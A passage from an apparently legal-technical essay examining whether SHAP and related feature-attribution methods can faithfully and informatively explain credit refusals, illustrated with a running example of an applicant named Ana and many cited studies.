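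With twenty features, there are more than two quintillion orders and about a million sets *S*, so software usually samples them or exploits the structure of the model. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts, fits a weighted sum to sample points as LIME does, but gives those points different weights. These weights force the sum to equal 90 at the reference point and 40 for Ana, and the result for Ana is again 30 and 20.

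### Choosing the reference point

The lender could have compared Ana with somebody else:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Gap to Ana's 40 | Points due to job | Points due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, low debt | 90 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Steady job, high debt | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No steady job, low debt | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The arithmetic is correct in all three rows, but each would lead to a different letter. A letter based on the first row would give two reasons, the job and then debt. One based on the second would mention only the job, and one based on the third would mention only debt.

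Each comparison has some merit. The first compares Ana with the best possible applicant. The second compares her with one who only just passes, so it focuses on what separates her from approval and identifies the one change that would get her the loan. The third shows how she differs from other people without steady jobs. This is an odd way to explain a refusal, because the lender would also have refused the applicant she is compared with. But many lenders compare a person with the average of all applicants, which includes people they refused.

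Researchers who apply SHAP to credit acknowledge this freedom to choose the reference. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) mentions reference applicants who have the best value on every feature, who have median values, or who differ least from the person refused. It recommends none of them, since the mathematics works with any. *Do not explain without context* (2021) runs SHAP on credit data with three reference groups (all customers, those who repaid and those who defaulted) and finds that a feature's importance depends on the group.

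The effect also occurs in larger examples. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available revolving credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap between her and them. They then compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average. Her use of revolving credit now contributed most, although neither her record nor the model had changed. The official commentary on the US rule for credit refusals describes comparisons both with applicants near the passing score and with all applicants, so a US lender can choose between them. An applicant who sees only the reasons can't tell which comparison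 the lender used.

### Filling in the missing features

When the reference point is a population, the lender also has to decide how to fill in the features it hasn't yet switched to Ana's values. It can draw them independently of the features already switched, or only from people who share the already switched values with Ana. The second method reflects the correlations in the data.

Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 40 had a steady job and low debt, 10 had a steady job and high debt, 10 had no steady job and low debt, and 40 had no steady job and high debt. Suppose also that a second lender ignores debt and gives 80 points to anyone with a steady job and 40 to anyone without. The average score is 60 and Ana scores 40, so SHAP has to divide the 20 missing points between her job status and her debt.

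If the lender fills in features independently, switching to high debt first leaves the average at 60, because half of all applicants have steady jobs. Debt therefore gets 0 points and the job gets all 20, which matches how the model works.

If the lender follows the correlations, it looks only at the 50 applicants with high debt. Forty of them have no steady job, so the group's average score is 48. Switching debt first now lowers the score by 12 points, and switching the job then lowers it by the remaining 8. In the other order, the job lowers it by 20 and debt has no effect. Averaged over the two orders, the job gets 14 points and debt gets 6. The model never uses debt, which gets a share only because people with high debt tend not to have steady jobs.

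Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes. Seven of its ten available features had no effect on the output, but SHAP with correlations gave all seven a share. With a single reference record, those features got zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a mortality model that does not use body mass index. SHAP with correlations still rated body mass index as highly important, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

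Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP accounts for correlations between features, and they assumed independence to simplify the computation. Filling in values independently has its own defect, since it can create people who couldn't exist. For example, a credit record contains a card's limit, its balance and the percentage of the limit in use. If software replaces only one of these, the three no longer agree, and the model has to score a record unlike any it has seen. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating the three as a single block and replacing them together.

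Independent filling with sensible blocks seems the safer choice for a company that has to explain the principles it "actually applied". Under the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case, a letter giving Ana's debt as a reason for the decision would be hard to defend if the model had never used it.

### The case for SHAP and the case against it

Users have good reasons to prefer SHAP to the older methods. It works with any model, and its shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. It is also consistent, meaning that a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. The Saabas method for trees also produces shares that add up, but they can violate consistency because the method follows only one order of features, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains. Lundberg and Lee showed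 that among methods that express an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley's is consistent, gives nothing to a missing feature and has shares that add up to the gap.

SHAP has also become a standard tool. By February 2024 its main software package had 193 million downloads, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, a popular package for counterfactual explanations. Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik concede that studies have found limitations but defend SHAP as "used extensively in the literature due to its demonstrated effectiveness". They point to discoveries in science, engineering and business that relied on it.

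Sundararajan and Najmi question how much the uniqueness result proves. Only one division satisfies the conditions once *v* is fixed, but *v* depends on the reference point and on how the user fills in missing features. Ana's three sets of reasons all come from this same method, applied with different choices of *v*.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that SHAP's usual definition can mislead people about which features matter. In one example, a model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. The output to be explained is the one the model gives when both features are 1.

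The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Fixing the first feature at 1 before the second raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing the second feature before the first raises the average to 1.25, and then fixing the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so the first feature has a SHAP value of zero. The second has a SHAP value of 0.25, although fixing the first feature at 1 is enough to guarantee the output of 1.

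Zero is the correct average of a gain and an equal loss, but anyone who reads a zero in an explanation will conclude that the feature didn't matter. The example depends on effects that cancel exactly, which will be rare in practice, though Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases for smooth models.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's averaging but redefines *v*(*S*) as 1 if fixing the features in *S* at the person's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take, and 0 if it doesn't. In their example, the first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0.

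The correction also works well for Ana's refusal. Having no steady job guarantees that her original lender refuses her, and high debt doesn't, so the correction attributes the whole refusal to her lack of a steady job. The lender doesn't have to choose a reference point. But part of the improvement comes from explaining the decision instead of the score. Ordinary SHAP would also attribute the whole refusal to the job if it were applied to the yes-or-no decision and Ana were compared with an applicant who has a steady job and low debt. Ana also can't learn from the corrected scores how many points she lost for each factor.

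For complex models, checking every possible combination of the other features takes too long, so the researchers' tool, nuSHAP, can instead check whether the prediction stays the same across a sample, which is a weaker guarantee. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on one dataset and about 0.7 on another, so their conclusion that the two are essentially unrelated is too strong. But on the three datasets with boosted trees, a common type of model in lending, it was between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether SHAP's ranking took account of the scores' signs. A company that switched tools would often have to change its stated reasons. The comparison can't by itself show which tool was right, because they measure different things.

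### How well the output fits legal demands

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked ten methods by how well they suit the AI Act. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted the scores by what they took each article to require. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, followed with 0.68. LIME scored no higher than 3 on any property, and its total by the formula is 0.40.

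The scores are judgements from the literature, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then reviewed and changed every one. They stress that the result only compares the methods with each other and doesn't prove compliance.

SHAP's lead depends on its top marks for naming only features that influenced the output and for missing none that did. Létoffé and colleagues' example contradicts both marks. If they fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's total would be 0.67, just behind Anchors. The ranking held when the researchers changed the legal weights, but they didn't vary the marks. Measuring faithfulness directly wouldn't easily settle the matter either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

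State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, contacted about thirty legal experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts acted as legal adviser to a bank that had refused a loan because a forest of decision trees, with an accuracy of about 81%, had classed the customer as high-risk. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the customer's own case: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals from DiCE, and if-then rules from LORE. They judged one correct refusal and one mistaken one.

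They found the chart of the whole model close to useless for the customer because it contained nothing about her. Eight of the nine saw the SHAP chart of the individual case. A small majority of them thought it gave too little information about the reasons for the decision, and they were evenly divided on whether it would help the customer contest the refusal. One said that customers would at least "know where to further inquire". Several found the chart confusing, and one suggested that plain text would serve an average customer better. They rated the counterfactuals slightly better for helping the customer contest the refusal.

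The experts were much more negative about using the individual SHAP chart to check whether the decision was lawful and fair, and most considered it inadequate. Their answers were nearly the same for the correct refusal and the mistaken one.

The study's nine legal experts are too few to represent the profession, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. The study also didn't test customers. But a better chart wouldn't resolve some of the experts' objections. One said in an interview that an explanation "is not meant for lawfulness" and usually serves to show what caused an output. Another said that most of the explanations lacked the kinds of argument a refused customer would want to make.

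## How much an attribution reveals about the model

Suppose Ana's lender explained its refusal by saying its model gave her a score of 40. That would be faithful, meaning true to what the model did, but it wouldn't be informative because it would only repeat the result. An explanation is informative if it rules out some ways the model could behave that the decision alone doesn't.

Ana's SHAP values do better. Suppose she knows that the lender uses a table with four cells. It tells her that she lost 30 points for her job status and 20 for her debt, compared with an applicant who has a steady job and low debt. The shares add up to 50, so that applicant must score 90. Let *b* be the score for a steady job with high debt, and *c* the score for low debt without a steady job. The job's share minus the debt's share works out as *b* − *c*, so *b* must be exactly 10 points higher than *c*. Ana can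 now rule out almost every possible table, but not these three:

| | Steady job, low debt | Steady job, high debt (*b*) | No steady job, low debt (*c*) | Ana | Single change that gets her to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her lender | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 | Steady job |
| Second table | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | Either one |
| Third table | 90 | 50 | 40 | 40 | Neither |

SHAP gives 30 and 20 for all of them. Her attribution is faithful and informative, but she can't tell from it whether paying off her debt would get her the loan.

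### An attribution that rules out nothing

With complex models, an applicant may learn even less. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which revises a paper from 2025, work out what a person can safely conclude from an explanation. Their argument narrows down the possible models step by step:

1. Let *F* be the set of models the applicant considers possible, such as all decision trees.
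2. She learns her own score. This leaves *F*predict, the models in *F* that give her record that score.
3. She receives an explanation. This leaves *F*explain, the models that give her record the same score and also produce the same explanation.
4. Draw a random sample *S* of other people. List every combination of scores that the models in *F*predict could give them, and do the same for *F*explain.

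The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a sample for which the second list is shorter:

Pr( *F*explain|*S* ⊊ *F*predict|*S* ) > 0

Here |*S* stands for the scores that a set of models can give to the people in *S*. If the two lists are the same with probability 1, the explanation is uninformative.

Checking whether *F*explain is smaller than *F*predict wouldn't be enough, because nearly every explanation rules out some model. The slope of a decision tree, for example, is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the slope at her record is zero can exclude only the trees that have a step exactly there, so she learns nothing about how the model treats anyone else. Otherwise the definition is easy to meet. An explanation passes even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the applicant, and it doesn't have to be useful to her.

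SHAP fails this generous test for decision trees of unlimited depth. For an applicant with an income of €31,412 and savings of €2,806, the software calculates SHAP values by mixing her income and savings with other people's. The result therefore depends only on the average score and on the scores of records that share at least one value with hers, such as her exact income.

If the features are continuous, a person's SHAP explanation doesn't narrow down the scores that the model could give a sample of other people. Nobody in the sample will have exactly her income or exactly her savings. We can therefore take a tree that fits her explanation and cut a box around each sampled person, small enough to contain no record that shares a value with hers, and give each box any score we choose. The boxes may shift the average score, but changes elsewhere in the tree can restore it. The new tree gives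 her the same score and SHAP values as before, and gives everyone in the sample the scores we chose.

The same holds for any finite number of explanations. An applicant who collected a thousand letters with SHAP explanations from other customers still couldn't rule out any set of scores for the next thousand customers.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Anchors, the if-then rules mentioned earlier, come with a precision, the share of people covered by the rule who receive the same decision.

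| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; polynomials of any degree | Functions with bounded slopes that also change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, filling in features independently | Trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees up to a fixed depth |
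| Anchors | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees up to a fixed depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactuals, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions that change at a limited rate, if the company also reports the score at the counterfactual |
| Counterfactuals, guaranteed to be the nearest | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

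The explanations in the right-hand column succeed for one of two reasons. Some guarantee a result for a whole region, as a rule without exceptions does. Others work because the model's output can't change arbitrarily fast or often, so its behavior at one point limits what it can do at others.

The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, because the features in such a model don't interact and SHAP recovers each one's contribution exactly. But if income's contribution can jump at any point, its value at €31,412 doesn't limit its value at €31,413.

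The theorem has two weaknesses as an account of lending. First, the proof for trees relies on continuous features, but a credit file also contains counts and categories, such as the number of missed payments, which many applicants share. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on a fixed grid, and Ana's table is a small grid. Second, the theorem uses a standard of certainty, so even a very unlikely tree counts. The tree in the proof has a special box for every stranger in the sample. No lender would get such a tree by fitting a model to past borrowers, and an applicant might reasonably disregard it. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future research, so experiments are needed to find out whether attributions work better on models that companies actually train.

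### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ran such experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They asked whether the score would go up or down if one feature rose slightly, which an applicant might well want to know.

Bilodeau and colleagues first proved a theorem about attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its shares add up to the gap between the model's prediction and a baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. They proved that, if the model can be moderately complex, nobody can rely on these methods to predict better than guessing whether its output will rise or fall when a feature increases. If a rule based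 on the attributions identifies every rising model with a probability of at least 70%, it will identify some falling model with a probability of at most 30%, which is no better than guessing "rising" 70% of the time.

If a lender scores people on income alone, an applicant's SHAP value is her score minus the average score. She may learn that her income lowered her score by 12 points relative to the average. But that number would be the same whether the score rises or falls with income near hers, as long as her score and the average don't change. Completeness makes her SHAP value depend on the average, and therefore on how the model scores people whose incomes are far from hers.

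The experiments used neural networks trained in the ordinary way on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were sets of images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the network's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting which way the output would move and at identifying the features to which it was sensitive. On the tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, because they use only the network's behaviour near the case being explained.

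This weakens the hope that ordinary training produces models well-behaved enough for SHAP to describe. The result may not hold for lenders that use tree ensembles, because none of the models studied was one.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten features, provided that its output can't change too fast. The test would never raise a false alarm and would catch more than 90% of real effects. Ana's lender needs only one run to see that low debt would give her 50 points. But this method requires being able to run the model, which Ana can't do.

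### Different reasons for the same refusal

Different attribution methods can give conflicting reasons for the same prediction, which is a reason to doubt that attributions reliably describe the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, but didn't mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

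Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, such as the fraction of top features that two explanations share. They applied these measures to six methods, eight models and four real datasets, and found that the explanations often disagreed. In an online study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

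Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong. Katakam (2026), who works at the credit company Credit Karma, tested the methods in *AGOP-IxG* on invented data for which he knew the right answer. He trained neural networks on tables with 20 features, only five or six of which mattered, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the true one. He used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When the true rule was a weighted sum, LIME scored 0.70 and SHAP 0.64. When features interacted, as Ana's job and debt do, SHAP fell to 0.47 and LIME to 0.23, and SHAP gave half of its total weight to features that were pure noise.

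These figures probably make the methods look worse than they are. Katakam judges attributions against the rule that generated the data, but a network may have learned some of the noise too, and an attribution that includes that noise would be faithful to the network. His standard for the harder tasks also multiplies slopes by feature values, much as his own method does, and that method scored best on most measures. But the drop in scores from sums to interactions is large and fits the theory.

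Developers can also train a model so that different attribution methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This may produce a simpler model that is easier to describe. But a company that trains its model for agreement can't offer that agreement as independent evidence that its explanations are right.

#### Running SHAP twice

SHAP can even disagree with itself. The software usually fills in missing features from a random selection of people, and a new selection can change the result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and repeated the calculation five times, each time with 100 randomly chosen people. For one type of neural network, they report how often two runs named different leading features:

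| Dataset | Records | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People for whom the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The shares hardly moved. But when several features have nearly equal shares, a small change can reorder them, and a letter that lists only the main reasons will then list different ones. Looking only at cases where the model was confident didn't help. On the largest credit dataset, the reasons for confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those for borderline ones.

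A company can reduce this problem by paying for more computing time. With 1,600 people instead of 100, the top three features on Give Me Some Credit differed in 19% of comparisons, down from 49%. On the small diabetes dataset, using everyone in the training data almost eliminated the differences. For tree ensembles, an exact version of SHAP gives the same answer every time. Summarising the population by a few typical people is a more doubtful fix, because the runs give consistent results but their top three features on Give Me Some Credit differed from those for the full population in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

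#### Two models, one decision

More computing can't remove the differences between models' attributions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, on 24 datasets from fields such as finance, healthcare and criminal justice. The study compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, using only the test cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. In 76.8%, at least one of the top three features was different.

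The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to trees being able to represent interactions between features, which weighted sums can't. This is plausible, but the study also used different versions of SHAP for the two kinds of model. When it used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, so some of the gap may come from the explanation method.

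The study calls such models "prediction-equivalent", although they agreed only on the yes-or-no result for the people compared. Their scores could differ, and so could their decisions about other people. The attributions of two different models should be expected to differ sometimes, and each can still be faithful to its own model.

If two equally plausible models would both refuse an applicant, the lender's choice between them affects only the reasons in her letter. An applicant who is told "short credit history" may spend a year building it without knowing that her income would have been the stated reason under the other model.

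Thackshanaramana suggests checking whether several models agree on an explanation before sending it in a letter. The company trains the models and averages the rank correlations between their attributions for that person. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth model agreed 34% of the time, and Thackshanaramana recommends sending such cases to a human. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly advises against giving a single, unqualified explanation when good models disagree.

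That would reflect the uncertainty, but it's hard to reconcile with the law. The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied", which are those of the model the company used, so it can't substitute an average over models it never used for decisions. It could add a warning that other models would have given other reasons, though it's unclear how that would help Ana.

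### Picking a harmless-looking explanation

So far, this section has assumed that the company is trying to explain its model honestly. However, the applicant wants material for a complaint, and the company, which writes the explanation, wants to avoid one. A company that would prefer a harmless explanation has plenty of room to find one, because it can choose the attribution method, the reference point, the random selection of people and the model itself, and can defend each choice on technical grounds. This is the central point of *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues.

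Thackshanaramana's study contains an example, although nobody in it was trying to deceive. On census income data, the top features of the logistic regression were education, sex and age. For the same people and the same predictions, the top features of a tree ensemble were marital status, relationship and occupation. A company worried about a discrimination claim could deploy the tree ensemble, and sex would no longer appear among the main reasons. But the model may still be using sex indirectly, because "relationship" in this dataset records whether a person is a husband or a wife.

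A company can also tamper with the model. Suppose a lender records whether applicants were born abroad and whether they have a short credit history, and that among its applicants the two always go together. People with neither score 80 and people with both score 40. No applicant has only one of the two, so the lender is free to choose the scores for those combinations:

| | Neither | Born abroad only | Short history only | Both | SHAP: born abroad | SHAP: short history |
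|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| Second version | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −40 |

Both versions treat every real applicant identically. But SHAP, which fills in features independently, also runs the model on combinations of features that no applicant has, and the resulting scores determine how it divides the 40 points. The lender can therefore move all 40 points from birthplace to credit history by changing two scores that nobody will ever receive. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that when two features always have the same value, SHAP is uninformative even for models on a simple grid.

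Developers can hide a model's discrimination from attribution methods even when its features don't coincide perfectly, as real ones rarely do. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. They built models that detected the artificial records and gave unbiased results for them, while discriminating against real people.

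An outsider would struggle to detect any of this. The expert in CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet wanted to test the company's account against other people's scores. That works for a points table, because a false account would soon contradict those scores. But if the model may be arbitrarily complex and its features are continuous, the theorem implies that some model will fit both the scores and the SHAP values, even if those values are misleading. An applicant has even less evidence, since she usually sees one decision and one explanation.

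A regulator that can run the model is in a better position because it can recalculate the SHAP values. It would need the lender's reference population and settings, and would have to check that it had received the model that made the decisions. Even then, recalculating would confirm only that the lender did the calculation correctly, and in the birthplace example the SHAP values are correct in both versions.

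### Attributions as hints for developers

Defenders of attribution can point to its success in debugging, where Günther and colleagues agree that it can be a useful heuristic. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the classifier of religious posts, the developers could confirm the fault by counting how often the word appeared in the training data. They used LIME only to decide where to look, so a wrong hint would have wasted just a few hours.

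An applicant can't check the hint an attribution gives her, and she may lose a year by acting on a wrong one. So the success of attributions in debugging doesn't carry over to letters sent to applicants. Developers can also be misled, since most of the responses in Krishna and colleagues' study showed no principled way of choosing between conflicting hints. A developer who suspects a particular feature can test it better by changing that feature and rerunning the model than by relying on an attribution.

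### How simple a model has to be

Companies can also avoid the theorem's result by using simpler models, since SHAP is informative for trees up to a fixed depth. But the applicant has to know the depth limit. Otherwise, her set *F* still includes more complex models that she can't rule out. A letter would have to include something like "our model bases each decision on at most four yes-or-no tests of your data".

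The limit on depth also has to be low. A boosted ensemble of 200 trees, each at most five questions deep, is within the range that Hwang and colleagues tested. It could in principle be rewritten as a single tree at most 1,000 questions deep, so the favourable part of the theorem applies. But the proof relies on a sample with more people than the tree has endpoints, and a tree of that depth can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ endpoints, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. SHAP therefore counts as informative for such an ensemble only in a theoretical sense that will never help a customer.

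A simple model doesn't guarantee a good attribution either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving a share to the group as a whole. Ana's lender has a model so simple that the lender could just send her the table, but she still couldn't tell from her SHAP values which change would get her the loan.

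### Explanation cards

A more practical proposal is for companies to leave the model as it is and accompany the explanation with a card stating what the recipient may and may not conclude. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, first presented in June and revised in October.

The main example is a decision tree trained on German credit data. The bank uses it to refuse an applicant who has no savings, and advises her to save 100 Deutschmarks. She will probably assume that saving more would also work, and that the advice will still hold if other things in her life change in the meantime. With a complex model, both assumptions might be wrong. She learns from the card that any amount above 100 marks is fine and that her housing and other loans make no difference. She also learns that the advice no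 longer holds if she opens a checking account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result.

This additional information makes the explanation informative in the theorem's sense, because it describes how the model behaves in a whole region instead of at one point. The researchers prove this, and also prove that the counterfactual is uninformative without such a region. The added information also gives the applicant something to object to. Few people would guess that opening a checking account could count against them, and she may want to ask the bank why it does.

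They also designed a SHAP card for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and older patients have higher values, so the doctor may think the predicted risk rises with age. In one of their examples, the SHAP value for age rises as the patient gets older, but the model's prediction falls because the SHAP values of other features change with age too. The card therefore shows the SHAP values of similar patients alongside the range of changes in the prediction when the software varies only age. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to rely on the SHAP values.

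Here the card works mainly as a warning. It can't correct an attribution that doesn't match the model's behaviour, and when the two don't match, the doctor learns more from the range than from the SHAP values. The researchers admit that the SHAP card is fairly technical, and they haven't yet tested either card on users. The loan card is much easier to read, but it describes a single tree, so the company can read the region in which the decision never changes directly from the branches. For a large ensemble, the company would have to search for such a region and might find only a tiny one, though the card would at least show this.

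Cards also depend on the company's honesty. A lender that picks a convenient attribution could pick a convenient region too, or leave out the checking account. But a statement such as "any amount above 100 marks is fine" is much easier to test than a SHAP value. A regulator with access to the model can try 150, 500 and 5,000 marks, and a single refusal would prove the card wrong.

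## Why an attribution cannot show that a decision was right

Suppose now that Ana's lender is honest, that its attributions are stable and that it sends a clear card with each one. She still wants to know whether it was right to refuse her. Many people expect explanations to help with this. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the hope for employees who review a system's suggestions: an explanation should help them notice discriminatory grounds or an obvious error. For an attribution, the argument goes like this:

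1. The attribution reports what moved the score.
2. A person who reads it can recognise a factor that shouldn't count.
3. If such a factor counted, the decision was wrong.

The experiments on SHAP already cast doubt on step 1. But the argument has problems even if every attribution is perfectly faithful.

An attribution explains how the model scored the record in the lender's file, whether or not that record is accurate. If Ana has had a steady job for two years but the file is out of date, SHAP still attributes a loss of 30 points to "no steady job" and 20 to high debt. Both are sensible factors for a lender to consider, but the refusal is still a mistake. So an attribution that lists only sensible factors doesn't show that the decision was right.

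Ana would notice this mistake because she knows she has a job, so telling her the reasons has a real benefit. But she could have found it just as well from a copy of her file, which would also contain entries whose share was too small to appear in the letter.

### What a surprising reason proves

The framework by Freiesleben and colleagues covers step 3. They judge a decision by the lender's own aims, and call it normatively or epistemically contestable if it isn't correct in that respect. They add two weaker findings about records close to the applicant's.

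| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid, or approved someone who wouldn't | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't follow from her true data and the lender's threshold | Wrong entries in her file; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some record close to hers | A counterfactual or an if-then rule that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
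| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some record close to hers | A LIME weight that points the wrong way |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse its decision. Explanations reach only the bottom two.

They illustrate this with a deep decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's explanation gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if borrowing more made people more likely to repay. One of the two decisions is probably wrong, but the explanation doesn't show whether it is the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

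A simple example from their appendix shows the problem precisely. Let *x* be an applicant's savings on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the true probability of repayment is also *x*. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.5. Its model estimates this probability as 2*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* beyond that, so the estimate rises to 1 and then falls back to 0.

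| Savings (*x*) | True probability | Model's estimate | Effect of slightly more savings | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Raises the estimate | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Lowers the estimate | Approve | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Lowers the estimate | Refuse | No |

The applicants at 0.6 and 0.9 get the same surprising explanation, that their savings count against them, but the model is right about the applicant at 0.6 and wrong about the one at 0.9. The applicant at 0.2 might learn that she would have got the loan with savings of 0.26, and object that so small a difference shouldn't matter. She would be right, but the lender's mistake is approving people at 0.26.

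All this depends on the reader's sense of what should count, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can go with unstable self-employment. Shapley values are even less useful here than LIME. Freiesleben and colleagues think the most promising variant of Shapley values can't reliably establish even that the model is inaccurate for people similar to the applicant, since it too depends on people who are very different.

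Almost every model makes some mistakes, so finding a mistake in a case similar to an applicant's is only weak evidence that the model was wrong about her. It may still be a good reason to ask for a review.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

The most straightforward evidence against a decision is a wrong entry in the file. If Ana's job record is wrong, correcting it raises her score to 60, and she qualifies under the lender's own rule. The lender could then defend the refusal only by denying that its model is any good. If the wrong entry is her debt, correcting it raises her score only to 50, and the refusal stands.

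Her attribution could easily mislead her about this. It attributes a loss of 20 points to her debt, and 40 plus 20 is 60, so she might expect the correction to get her the loan. But the 20 is an average, and low debt adds only 10 points for someone without a steady job.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting people see the data a company used and run the model on a limited number of alternative records. They call this what-if access. Ana would need three queries to learn the lender's whole table. With a larger model she would learn much less, but she could still find out whether a correction matters before she spends weeks proving it.

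#### Facts the model never considered

Perhaps Ana has signed a contract for a permanent job that starts next month. The lender's file on her is accurate, but the lender's table has no column for this fact. An attribution can't reveal the omission, because it divides the score only among the features the model has.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. In their notation, *X* stands for the features in the model, *E* for the additional facts and *Y* = 1 for repayment. The new facts overturn a refusal if

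P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) ≤ *τ* but P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *E*) > *τ*

They argue for taking such facts into account by citing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. For example, a professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at her earlier drafts, even if the detection software can't.

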